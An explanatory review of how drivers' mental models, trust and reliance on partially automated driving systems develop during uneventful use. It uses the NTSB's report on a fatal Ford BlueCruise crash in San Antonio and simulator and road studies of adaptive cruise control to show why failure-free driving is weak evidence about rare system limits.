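# How drivers' mental models of automated driving form in ordinary use and carry into critical situations

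## What are mental models, trust and reliance in automated driving?

Automated driving systems do some or all of the driving, such as holding a speed, keeping a gap to the car ahead and steering within the lane. Most drives with such a system pass without incident, and drivers form an idea of what the system can do from those drives. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this idea a mental model. They distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude towards the system, and from reliance, which is how the driver uses it. All three matter most in the rare situations that the system cannot handle, when the driver has seconds to act.

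One such occasion was on the night of 24 February 2024 in San Antonio, Texas. A 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 in a Ford Mustang Mach-E, using BlueCruise, Ford's system that steers and controls speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. He had bought the car new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. A Honda was stopped in his lane. The road was straight and lit, and he had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. He was following directions to a charging station, and in the last five seconds he looked mostly at the centre screen. Neither he nor the car braked or steered to avoid the Honda. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died.

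The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains part of this in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The car's speed control is a form of adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Ford designed it so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford did not mention this in the owner's manual.

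### Knowing, trusting and relying

A mental model is a driver's internal picture of what the system can do, what it cannot do and how it will behave in a given situation. It may be incomplete or wrong. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) argues that a driver's mental model improves with the range of situations the driver has met, so miles or hours are a poor measure of experience. For example, the Ford's cruise control can brake for a stationary car below 65 mph if its sensors identify the hazard. A driver who has watched it do so on a slower road has evidence that the car stops for stationary cars. That belief is false at 75 mph, and driving another thousand miles behind moving traffic would not reveal the error.

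Most researchers take their definition of trust from a 2004 review, Lee and See's *Trust in automation*. Trust, on this definition, is a person's attitude that an agent, here the driving system, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See place it in a sequence borrowed from social psychology: beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude feeds an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. The mental model supplies beliefs, trust is the attitude, and reliance is the action, such as leaving the system on, looking away from the road or not intervening. (What the car then does feeds back into the driver's beliefs.)

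One step does not always lead to the next. Workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of switching modes also affect how people use automation, whatever they think of it. A driver who doubts that the car will respond to a stationary vehicle may still leave the automation on at the end of a long day, because steering by hand is tiring, but watch the road closely. Reliance comes in degrees, and this driver, who relies on the system without trusting it much, still relies on it less than one who reads the map while it is on.

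The San Antonio driver seems to show the opposite combination: he knew the system's limits but relied on it heavily. The NTSB concluded that he understood how BlueCruise worked, including its limits, and that he looked away because he had come to over-rely on it. The evidence that he understood the system is fairly thin, consisting of his ownership of the car, its mileage and a conversation with Ford about two weeks after the crash. Through his lawyer, he declined to be interviewed by the investigators. Even if he knew in general that he had to watch the road, nothing in the investigation shows that he knew about the 65 mph threshold. The investigators also inferred his trust from where he looked, without measuring it, and drivers without any automation look at navigation screens too.

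Calibration is how well trust matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A Mach-E driver with highly specific trust would be at ease with the steering and with the car's response to moving traffic, but warier of its response to stationary vehicles above 65 mph. A driver who trusts "the car" as a whole has one level of trust for all three, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

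### What each level asks of the person

Engineers classify these systems with a scale from the standards body SAE International. The scale, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, a system that can drive wherever a trained human could. ACC on its own is Level 1. Three of the levels matter here, and they differ in what the person has to do.

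At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise throughout and remains responsible. Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system even in its hands-free mode. The driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road, and a camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking. At Level 3 the system drives by itself under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person may look away but must take over within a reasonable time when asked. At Level 4 the system does not need the person to take over as long as it stays within the area and conditions it was built for. The usual example is a local driverless taxi.

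An accurate mental model therefore differs at each level. A Level 2 driver needs to know what the car may fail to respond to, because it may give no warning. A Level 3 driver mainly needs to know when the car will prompt the driver to take over and how to do so. Level 4 passengers need to know little about either, so Walker and colleagues worry less about overtrust at that level than about people refusing to use a capable system.

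Drivers do not reliably distinguish the levels of automation as engineers do. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, had 16 drivers use a car with both a Level 2 and a Level 3 mode on a public highway near Gothenburg. A human driver hidden in the back seat simulated the Level 3 system. Although the researchers explained both modes and their limits beforehand, they counted 25 cases of mode confusion, in which drivers misjudged or mixed up the modes, among eight of the drivers over drives of about 45 minutes. Some let go of the wheel at Level 2. Others kept supervising at Level 3, and one of them explained, "I consider myself responsible 100% of the time." That driver relied on the system less than it allowed, citing legal responsibility rather than doubts about the technology.

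### Limits, malfunctions and requests

A system limit is a situation the system was not designed to handle. The Ford's cruise control reached one in San Antonio. At long range, sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and a car that braked for each of them would endanger the traffic behind it. Ford therefore chose to accept that the system would miss some stopped vehicles. Rare situations at or beyond a limit are often called edge cases.

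A malfunction is a failure to do what the system was designed to do, as when a sensor breaks. If the car detects the fault, it can alert the driver. If it gives no warning, the malfunction is a silent failure. The cruise control in San Antonio followed its design, so by these definitions this was not a silent failure. But a driver can't easily tell the difference, because in both cases the car drives on towards the obstacle and the display does not change.

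A takeover request is a signal telling the driver to resume control. It can follow a malfunction, but a Level 3 system that is working properly can also issue one when it detects that it is reaching the limit of the conditions it was designed for, such as a work zone ahead. A takeover request differs from an attention alert. The San Antonio driver received two attention alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and both were responses to his eyes rather than to the Honda.

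Experiments differ in which of these events they stage. For example, *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) treated takeover requests and malfunctions as separate events in its simulator studies of trust. Results from one kind of event do not necessarily apply to another, because responding to a chime is a different task from noticing, unprompted, that the car is not slowing down.

### Measuring what drivers know

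Researchers usually measure mental models with a test. NHTSA's *Pre-Drive Questionnaire*, written for a study by the US vehicle safety regulator, contains 34 statements that drivers mark true or false. One statement is that the system may not correctly detect stopped vehicles in the driver's lane. After each answer, drivers rate their confidence on a four-point scale from none to high. The rating separates guesses from firm beliefs, which is useful because a driver who is sure of something false has no reason to check it.

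The share of correct answers can mislead. Huang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring Factors Related to Drivers' Mental Model of and Trust in Advanced…* (2024), gave 287 Chinese owners of cars with Level 2 systems 49 statements, of which 34 described functions or limitations that really exist. On a simple true/false scoring, an owner who agreed with everything would get 69 per cent right while knowing nothing. The researchers therefore borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, a method for separating what people can tell apart from their general readiness to say yes. Let H be the rate at which a person accepts true statements, F the rate at which the person accepts false ones, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In their standard form the measures are:

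- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is zero when the person cannot tell real from invented;
- response bias, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], which is negative when the person leans towards yes.

For statements about ACC functions, the owners averaged a d′ of 0.4 and a c of −1.1. Someone with exactly those scores would accept about 90 per cent of the real functions and about 82 per cent of the invented ones. Owners who trusted the system more had a stronger bias towards believing that a function existed, but trust was not associated with d′. This was a single survey of volunteers from online owners' groups, 262 of them men, so it cannot show whether trust inflates belief or the reverse. It does suggest that a percentage score reflects both knowledge and a bias towards believing that functions exist.

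The answer key is also a problem. Huang and colleagues sensibly scored each answer against the manual for the owner's own model, but a key built from the Mach-E's manual would have left out the 65 mph threshold. The statement about stopped vehicles in the NHTSA questionnaire would not have shown whether a driver knew about the threshold either, because a driver can correctly mark that the system "may not" detect a stopped vehicle and still assume that it nearly always does.

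The most serious weakness is that a test may not capture what a driver expects in the moment. Reading a statement about stopped vehicles brings them to mind, but very little does so on a nearly empty interstate at 9:48 p.m. The NTSB reasoned that the sparse traffic would have led drivers to expect a clear road. It cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of driving scenes. When only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 per cent of trials, though presumably they all knew what a hazard looks like. Similarly, a driver could get full marks on the questionnaire and, an hour later, approach a stationary car without thinking of the relevant fact.

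Asking drivers to talk while they drive records their thoughts closer to when they have them. Novakazi and colleagues did this, filmed the drives and interviewed everyone afterwards. This allowed them to learn that one driver expected the Level 3 mode to work well in the city because of something the driver had read. The method is slow, which keeps samples small, and talking about the system may make people focus on it more than they normally would.

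### Measuring trust and reliance

In trust questionnaires, respondents rate how much they agree with a set of statements. The NHTSA form has 12, rated from 1 to 7, some negative ("The system is deceptive") and some positive ("The system is reliable"). Such scales mostly measure trust in the system as a whole, so they cannot show that a driver trusts the steering but doubts the braking. They can also measure related concepts along with trust. Both the NHTSA form and the shorter scale that Huang and colleagues used include a statement about being familiar with the system, so part of the link that the Chinese survey found between familiarity and trust was built into the questionnaire.

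A single trust rating, say from 1 to 7, takes a few seconds, so researchers can repeat it during a drive to track how trust changes. However, they can't check the consistency of a single answer. Walker and colleagues advise using one-item measures only when there is no alternative, and confirming the results in later studies.

Because reliance is behaviour, researchers can observe it directly, most often through gaze. The result depends heavily on the rule used to interpret glances. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the car's monitoring system classed the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, although the raw record shows glances of 1 to 1.6 seconds at the screen and only brief ones at the road. The system's five-second distraction timer restarted whenever he looked at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. A better rule would have caught his distraction,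 but the problem in a second crash from the same investigation, in Philadelphia a week later, is harder to fix. The system recorded that driver, who had been drinking, as looking at the road for the full five seconds, while a photograph from the car's camera shows her holding what looks like a phone in her line of sight. Even looking at the road doesn't guarantee that a driver will respond to a hazard, since drivers on a test track have looked straight at an obstacle and still driven into it.

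Disengagements, the occasions on which a driver switches the system off, are easy to count, but the count does not show why the driver did it. People may switch off because they distrust the car or because their exit is coming up. Sometimes the record does not show whether the driver or the system acted. In the data that Ford collected from the San Antonio car, the NTSB could not tell which of several mode changes the driver had made and which the system had made.

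Response time, the interval between a hazard or a request and the driver's first braking or steering, is the measure closest to what matters for safety, but it depends on visibility, skill and where the driver was looking as well as on trust. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds. They were driving manually, so trust in automation did not cause the delay. Some drivers, like the two in these crashes, never respond, so a study has to count collisions as well as measure response times.

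## How could ordinary driving shape reliance in an emergency?

The idea that everyday use shapes what people do when a machine fails is older than automated cars. It comes from research on industrial control rooms, where operators watch automatic equipment for hours and step in when something goes wrong. Muir argued in 1987 that these operators first need a mental model to predict what the system will do. As Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) point out, this makes trust depend on understanding. Muir also borrowed a sequence from research on couples, who first find each other predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in each other.

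In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) tested these ideas on operators of a simulated process plant. The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. The stages of trust came in the opposite of the theory's order, with faith first. Trust also changed very little with experience, apart from a few exceptions, which fits poorly with a theory about learning from use.

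Lee and See explain the reversed order by distinguishing three kinds of information that people can base trust on. Performance is what the system does, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for. Muir and Moray's operators had read about the automation's purpose before they saw it do anything, so their trust started with purpose. New car owners are in a similar position because they know the system's name and advertising before they drive with it. People also infer one kind of information from another. A driver who watches the car slow smoothly behind a lorry has seen only performance, but may conclude that the car detects whatever is in front of it, which is a belief about process.

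The experimental basis is weaker than the frequent citations suggest. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Trust in automation. Part II*, by Lee and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. They used a simulated pasteurising plant, as the original study did, but their data did not match the original pattern.

Other experiments also support the theory. Lee and Moray's experiments of 1992 and 1994, which Lee and See review, tracked operators' trust as faults occurred. The effect of a fault was largest at first and then faded exponentially. In the simplest version, if a fault lowers trust by an amount D, about D·e^(−t/τ) of the drop remains after time t. The time constant τ is large when trust adjusts slowly. An equation of this type accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in operators' reliance. Operators whose self-confidence exceeded their trust in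 the automation tended to take manual control.

Drivers' trust changes slowly, which is a problem when a car's capability drops suddenly. This can happen when a stopped vehicle comes into view, while the driver's trust is still based on the last few months of driving.

### The feedback loop

Lee and See proposed that beliefs shape reliance and that reliance in turn shapes beliefs. People can find out how an automatic pump or a cruise control performs only by letting it work. Drivers who switch on cruise control usually see it succeed, so they come to trust it and use it more, while those who leave it off learn little about it and have no reason to trust it more. Two people with almost the same initial trust in a system can therefore end up trusting it to very different degrees because only one of them tried it in the first week.

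The loop also runs through attention. People monitor a system less once they trust it, so they may miss its occasional faults and their trust can keep growing. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people who had to watch highly reliable automation while doing other tasks detected its failures poorly. In an earlier study, people whose only task was to watch the automation caught almost all of its failures. Later experiments also found poor detection among experienced pilots and when failures were rare.

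Operators may miss a failure because they trust the system too much, but Moray proposed another explanation. Checking a gauge takes time from other work, so someone who expects few failures may sensibly check it seldom and accept missing some. The operators' behaviour would be the same in both cases, but in the second they would have judged the system correctly and been unlucky. This explanation is harder to accept for a driver at motorway speed, because one missed failure can kill someone, but it is a reason not to treat every glance away from the road as a sign of overtrust.

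In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory test with advice from an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. This asymmetry should limit overtrust, since one visible mistake can cancel several good results, but it has no such effect during months in which the driver sees no mistakes. The finding may also not apply to driving, because a wrong answer on the memory test put nobody in danger.

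Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, suggest that trust changes drivers' behaviour by lowering the risk they perceive. Their model draws on risk homeostasis, a theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep perceived risk near a level they accept. As a driver comes to trust the car, perceived risk falls below that level, and the driver compensates by taking more risk, perhaps by reading a message. Liu and Hiraoka do not test the model. They also note that drivers have difficulty recognising their own overtrust because they would have to know, at that moment, that the system cannot cope with what is ahead, and they usually find this out afterwards.

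### From first expectations to a revised model

Hoff and Bashir later sorted trust into three layers, which most research on automated cars has adopted in some form. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, and varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust is trust in a particular system at a particular moment, such as while overtaking in rain, and depends partly on how confident the driver feels. Learned trust comes from what the person already knows. Part of it forms before the first drive, and the rest, called dynamic learned trust, changes with use.

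People who tend to trust automation may still monitor it carefully. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using. This explanation is a guess, but the result makes it hard to predict from personality alone who will miss a failure.

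Walker and colleagues think that Hoff and Bashir's situational and learned layers overlap too much. A driver's trust on a wet bend tonight depends on what the car did on earlier bends, so it is partly learned. They therefore divide trust into the expectations that a driver brings to the car and the calibration that happens during use, and describe the process as a cycle:

1. Before driving, the person forms an initial mental model from the media, other people and any manual, coloured by personality.
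2. This model sets the initial level of trust.
3. In a given situation, trust influences how far the driver relies on the system.
4. The driver sees what the car does and judges whether relying on it was right.
5. The driver revises the mental model, which changes trust before the next situation.

Walker and colleagues, citing a study of first-time ACC users, write that limits drivers never meet on the road disappear from their mental models. For example, a driver might read that ACC keeps a safe gap but may struggle on bends. On her first motorway trip, she keeps her foot over the brake. When the car slows behind a van by itself, she decides she didn't need to do that, and on the next trip she rests her foot on the floor. After twenty trips without a sharp bend, she may have forgotten the warning.

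In the same sentence they say that the cycle can improve inferences about situations the driver has not experienced, and both claims can be true. Someone who has felt the car wander slightly on medium bends has a reason to expect worse on sharp ones. But if the car gives no sign of a weakness until it reaches its limit, as with the stopped Honda in San Antonio, the driver can forget the warning with more driving and learn nothing to replace it.

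The claim that drivers' mental models affect safety through trust deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Manser, Campbell and colleagues (2023) state it as a premise in *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*. They had 48 drivers use Level 3 and Level 4 systems in a simulator and measured their mental models and trust by questionnaire. They left the drivers' responses to a staged failure for a later publication, so the reported results cannot show whether any effect of mental models on behaviour came through trust.

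Reliance depends on more than trust in the car. Walker and colleagues point out that drivers also hold beliefs about themselves, such as that they can take back control if the system fails. A driver with modest trust in the car may still look away for three seconds because she is sure she could recover. Months of uneventful driving do not test that belief, since she has never had to recover from anything. An experiment that measures only trust in the car would miss this belief.

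### What counts as experience

Walker and colleagues propose measuring a driver's experience by the number of distinct situations in which the driver has been able to judge the car's behaviour, rather than by hours or kilometres, because the mental model changes only when the driver learns something. By this measure, a commuter who has followed traffic around the same wide motorway curve 500 times is still inexperienced. Another driver may have learned more in a week that included roadworks, heavy rain and a motorcycle cutting in.

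The proposal has a serious gap, which Walker and colleagues admit. There is no agreed definition of a situation from the driver's point of view, including when it starts and ends, what makes it unique, and when two situations are similar. A situation is easier to define for the machine, because its sensors' range and update rate determine the stretch of space and time it deals with. Without a definition for drivers, researchers cannot count situations consistently, and two teams could report very different totals for the same drive.

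According to the theory, past situations guide behaviour in similar ones, but without an independent measure of similarity, researchers cannot use it to predict how a driver will respond in an emergency. A driver who meets a stopped car at 75 mph will rely on the system if he regards this as one more case of "a car ahead", and may not if he regards it as something new. Researchers can explain either response after the fact. To predict the response, they would have to establish beforehand which situations the driver groups together, for instance by asking drivers to sort scenes by what they expect the car to do.

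### How perception forms the model

Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, comes closer to showing how drivers group situations by looking at what they notice and how they describe it. She combined four studies: a survey of about 2,000 drivers in Germany, Spain, China and the United States; seven months of data from 132 cars, with 12 follow-up interviews; a road study with 20 drivers near San Francisco; and the Gothenburg road study of mode confusion. Whatever the level of automation, drivers' accounts dealt with three questions: when can I use the system, what does the vehicle do, and what should I do? The answers affect each other, so a driver who thinks he may let go of the wheel will expect more of the car.

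Perception feeds this model from two directions. One is the information reaching the senses, from displays and chimes to the feel of the car braking. The other is what psychologists call a perceptual set, a readiness to perceive things in a certain way. Novakazi includes preconceptions, previous experience, perceived safety and trust in it. The driver interprets the car's movements in the light of these. One Gothenburg participant described a smooth merge by saying that the system "saw the car" and also noticed the vehicle behind. All the driver could observe was a change of speed. (A hidden person drove the car in that study's Level 3 mode, so the impression may even have been right.)

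Each drive confirms the driver's mental model if the system does what the driver expects, while a new kind of event may lead the driver to revise it. But a drive can confirm a false belief as easily as a true one. For example, if a driver meets only moving traffic for a month, the car's behavior fits both the belief that it slows for every vehicle ahead and the belief that it slows only for vehicles its sensors have registered as moving. The first belief is easier to hold because it is simpler.

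Drivers may also hold a correct belief that they fail to use. Novakazi discusses an earlier model by Seppelt and Victor, who distinguish a general mental model, built from manuals and marketing, from an applied one, built from use. The general model may include the fact that the car can miss stationary objects, while the applied model, which guides the driver from moment to moment, includes only the experience that the car has always slowed down in time. Seppelt and Victor treat mismatches between the two as important for understanding reliance. Predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly compares its predictions with sensory input, offers one explanation of why the expectation built from use might override the general knowledge.

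Novakazi's model is a plausible synthesis but has not been tested directly. She coded the material alone, although colleagues reviewed her interpretations, and much of it is drivers' accounts of their own thinking. In the Walker cycle, trust follows from the mental model, whereas in Novakazi's model it also shapes what the driver perceives and therefore the mental model itself. Both effects can occur in a loop, and either could explain the link between trust and belief in the Chinese owner survey.

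### Three inferences from a clean record

Suppose a driver has used a Level 2 system for months without trouble and now faces danger ahead. If she keeps relying on the car because of those past drives, she is treating them as evidence about the current situation. How good that evidence is depends on what she infers from it.

A driver may infer that the car will do a familiar task when more is at stake. If it has kept its distance behind hundreds of slowing lorries, she may expect it to do the same behind one carrying petrol. The petrol does not affect her car's radar or brakes, so her experience is good evidence if the speed, distance, light and weather are within the range she has seen. But whether to rely on the car also depends on the consequences of a failure. One failure in a thousand may be tolerable if it means a hard stop, but not if it means a fire.

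High-stakes situations also tend to involve a different task. A lorry that brakes to avoid a collision slows much more abruptly than one joining a queue. Liu and Hiraoka give the example of a driver who expects ACC to handle an emergency stop. ACC is meant to spare the driver effort, while a separate function, automatic emergency braking, is meant to reduce or avoid crashes. Seeing ACC handle many gentle slowdowns doesn't show a driver that it can handle an emergency stop.

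The driver may instead extend her inference to a different task that looks the same. To her, a slow car and a stopped car are both cars in the way, but a system may handle one and ignore the other. Novakazi describes a scenario in which a car keeps its distance from moving vehicles but does not respond to stationary objects, and its driver wrongly assumes that it will stop at a red light. Manser and colleagues programmed a similar limitation into their simulator. The Level 3 car followed ordinary cars without difficulty but tailgated a motorcycle, and for half the drivers the icon on the instrument panel stayed green throughout.

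No amount of uneventful driving supports this inference, because the drives do not include the task. They may still increase the driver's confidence, since each slow car the system handles feels like another successful test. An engineer who knew how the radar filters its signals could reason correctly from one task to the other, but people do not learn how the filtering works by driving.

Finally, she may infer from months of smooth operation that the system seldom breaks. This is real evidence, though it weakens if parts age or a software update changes the system. But she has never seen a sensor fail, so her experience is no guide to what the car would do if one did, and it gives her no reason to expect a warning. A driver who has heard the car chime every time it lost the lane markings might assume that it chimes for every problem, until it fails without warning.

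### What failure-free driving can establish

Even where the inference is sound, a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. The following figures are hypothetical.

Suppose that the system fails with probability p each time it meets a certain kind of situation, such as closing on a slower car. The chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit on p at the value for which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

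(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

After 300 clean encounters, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 per cent. At ten encounters a day, a 1 per cent failure rate would still mean one failure every ten days on average. To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, the driver would need 300,000 clean encounters. For a kind of situation she has never met, the number of encounters n is zero, and (1 − p)ⁿ equals 1 whatever the failure rate p, so her record sets no bound on how often the system would fail.

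Drivers can also cover long distances without meeting a rare limit. If a limit arises once per 10,000 km on average, a driver would expect to meet it 0.6 times in 6,000 km. If encounters occur at random and at a constant rate, about 55 per cent of drivers (e^(−0.6)) would never meet the limit over that distance, 33 per cent would meet it once and 12 per cent more than once. The share who had never met it would fall to 5 per cent after about 30,000 km.

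The 3/n rule assumes that encounters are independent and that the failure rate stays the same, but real driving often breaks these assumptions. A commuter's 300 encounters might all come from the same 30 places on one road. If the car behaves the same way at each place every day, he has closer to 30 observations, and the bound rises to roughly 10 per cent. A software update may also change the failure rate, in which case he would have to start counting again.

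The rule also assumes that the driver would notice a failure. A driver who always brakes before the car does never learns what it would have done. If the driver is looking at a phone, they may not realise that the car braked late, and Walker and colleagues warn that other activities can hinder calibration for this reason. Both drivers will remember no failures, though neither has observed how well the car brakes by itself.

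The calculation for distance assumes that every driver meets the limit at the same rate, which is doubtful. If half of them use roads where the limit arises twice as often, and the other half use roads where it never arises, the average is unchanged, but about 65 per cent will now drive 6,000 km without meeting it. Any such variation raises this share. Drivers who don't meet the limit on their usual roads have the cleanest records, but no experience of it when a holiday or a diversion takes them somewhere new.

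Drivers also have evidence from beyond their own experience with the system, and it can justify more trust than that experience does. Manufacturers test their cars over far more kilometres than any owner drives, and regulators can investigate defects. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession. But this evidence helps drivers only to the extent that the people who know the system's limits disclose them, and Ford left the 65 mph threshold out of the Mach-E's manual.

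## How do first expectations change during uneventful driving?

Drivers have expectations of an automated driving system before they first switch it on. In *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018) asked 106 employees of the Dutch national infrastructure ministry to rate how far they would trust a Level 2 car in 12 situations. None of the employees had ever ridden in one, and they gave these ratings before going out in real cars. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings averaged 4.2 for ordinary motorway traffic, 3.6 for a motorway bend and 2.7 for a deer running across the road.

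Some of the ratings were too high. The cars, all 2016 models, occasionally strayed out of their lane on tight bends, and none of them could detect a deer. Walker and colleagues suspect that news reports, dealers and manufacturers had raised people's expectations, and they note that Tesla's website opened at the time with the words "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Cars". This is a guess, since the ratings don't show where the expectations came from. The overestimation was also milder than it sounds, because a score of 2.7 is below the midpoint of the scale. On balance, the group already doubted that the car would brake for the deer.

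### Names and advertising

The Dutch study included cars with Tesla's Autopilot, Mercedes's Drive Pilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist, which were all Level 2 systems with similar functions. Someone who knew only the names might suppose that Autopilot drives the car while Pilot Assist helps the driver.

The study can't show whether people suppose this. Each participant drove or rode in two of the cars and then rated Level 2 cars in general, so the ratings can't be separated by brand. The systems also differed in ways that could justify different levels of trust. The Tesla and the Mercedes could change lanes when the driver signalled, but the Volvo could not. Researchers would need to give different people the same system under different names to isolate the effect of a name.

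Advertising also affects which facts a driver hears. In a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues, some drivers received text or video that promoted trust in the system, and others received material that lowered it. The first group spent longer looking at a task unrelated to driving (cited in Manchon, Bueno and Navarro, 2022, *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers’ behaviour*). So a description alone can change how much drivers rely on the system, at least at first. Whether the change lasts depends on what they then see the car do.

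### Three descriptions of one cruise control

Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested this in a driving simulator experiment, which Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, also reports. They selected 51 people from 396 applicants and formed three matched groups of 17, each of which read a different description of the same ACC. The correct description covered the problems the drivers would meet, while the idealised one left them out. The "wrong" description warned of additional problems that never occurred.

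Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. The route included situations that the ACC could not handle because of its sensors' limitations. The dissertation sometimes calls these events failures, but the ACC did not malfunction.

The groups' mental models started far apart and moved towards that of the correctly informed group. Trust and acceptance (roughly, how useful and welcome drivers found the system) rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers and also among the overcautious group, which started lower. But drivers who had read the idealised description started with slightly higher trust and acceptance, then lost some of both over the three drives and did not regain them.

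All three groups encountered the same limits, but trust fell only in the group that hadn't expected them. This qualifies Muir and Moray's finding that any sign of incompetence lowers trust, because drivers seem to lose less trust over a weakness they already know about. It also gives manufacturers a commercial reason to disclose limits that buyers are likely to encounter.

Beggiato also measured behaviour by counting how often participants completed a visual task that they worked on throughout each drive. A driver who expects trouble should pause the task and watch the road. The correctly informed drivers worked more slowly on the task before the difficult situations arose, while drivers given the idealised description began to do so only after meeting each problem once. Drivers who had read about problems that never occurred were already less alert to them on the second drive. Unlike a questionnaire,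 this measure doesn't remind drivers of the system's limits.

Drivers learned little of this from uneventful driving. Those given the idealised description corrected their beliefs because they ran into the system's limits within the first 56 km. If the route had contained none, nothing would have contradicted the description, and their trust would probably have risen like everyone else's. An idealised description could keep trust high for years if it is wrong about a limit that most owners never meet, and only the few who did meet that limit would learn of the error.

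The overcautious group is closer to the ordinary owner. These drivers had read about a problem that didn't exist in the simulator, and when it never appeared, they soon and rightly stopped expecting it. An owner who has read a true warning about a rare limit also drives for months without encountering it, and can't tell from that experience whether the warning was true.

### Ten drives on one route

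Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, recruited 15 drivers who had never used ACC. The drivers read the relevant parts of the owner's manual, including its list of limits, and then drove the same route on real roads ten times over two months.

Trust, acceptance and skill in using the system all followed what psychologists call the power law of learning, in which each repetition brings a smaller gain than the one before. In a simple form, the gap between a driver's current level and the level the driver will eventually reach is

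gap after N sessions = a·N^(−b),

where a is the gap after the first session and b sets how quickly it closes. If b were 1, say, half the gap would remain after the second session, a fifth after the fifth and a tenth after the tenth. In the study, the largest part of the learning came in the first session. Everything had levelled off, at a fairly high level, after the fifth, which was 185 km or about three and a half hours of driving. Trust did not decline in the remaining sessions.

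A commuter who drives 40 minutes each way reaches three and a half hours of driving in less than three working days. Trust could settle in that time, before the driver has seen much of what the car might face. If a limit arises once per 10,000 km on average, as in the earlier example, the chance of meeting it within 185 km is under 2 per cent.

The levelling-off may be due as much to the route as to the drivers. By the fifth trip along the same road, a driver has met most of the situations that occur there, and could start learning again on an unfamiliar road. This would fit the proposal to measure experience in distinct situations rather than in kilometres. Ten sessions are also too few to distinguish a power law from other curves that rise quickly and then flatten, although the practical lesson about timing doesn't depend on the exact curve.

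All 15 drivers had read the manual, and the dissertation restricts the finding to drivers fully informed about the system's limits. In the simulator, when people without that information ran into the limits, their trust fell instead of following a learning curve. The study therefore describes careful new owners on a familiar road, and can't be used to predict how trust develops in drivers who skipped the manual.

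### Why unmet limits fade

While trust was settling at a high level, limits that the 15 drivers had read about but never encountered tended to drop out of their mental models. Beggiato and colleagues think of a mental model as a network of pieces of knowledge. Experience activates some pieces, and the ones it doesn't activate fade.

Drivers could stop taking account of a limit they were warned about in at least two ways. They could forget the warning, since people remember less of a manual two months after reading it, whether or not they drive in between. Or they could expect trouble, see none and decide that the warning didn't matter. Only in the second case would uneventful driving itself teach drivers to disregard the limit.

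Neither study had a comparison group that read the same manual, waited two months without driving and then took the same test. Such a group would distinguish the effects of forgetting from those of inference. The drop in alertness by the second simulator drive seems to result from inference because it came so soon, but the three drives were spread over six weeks, so some forgetting could have occurred between them.

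Drivers can be reasonable to doubt a warning after uneventful driving. Suppose a driver gives even odds that a warning applies to her car, and that a real problem would show up on any one drive with probability q. After n drives without it, the odds that the problem is real have fallen to (1 − q)ⁿ to 1. If a real problem would appear on half of all drives, three uneventful drives reduce her belief from 50 per cent to 11 per cent. If it would appear on one drive in fifty, ten uneventful drives reduce her belief only to 45 per cent. If she began 95 per cent sure of that rarer problem, because the warning came from the manufacturer, she should still be about 94 per cent sure after those ten drives. Uneventful driving is therefore much weaker evidence against a warning about a rare problem than against one about a common problem. A driver who discounts both warnings at the same rate will underestimate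 the rare problem, which she has also had no practice in handling.

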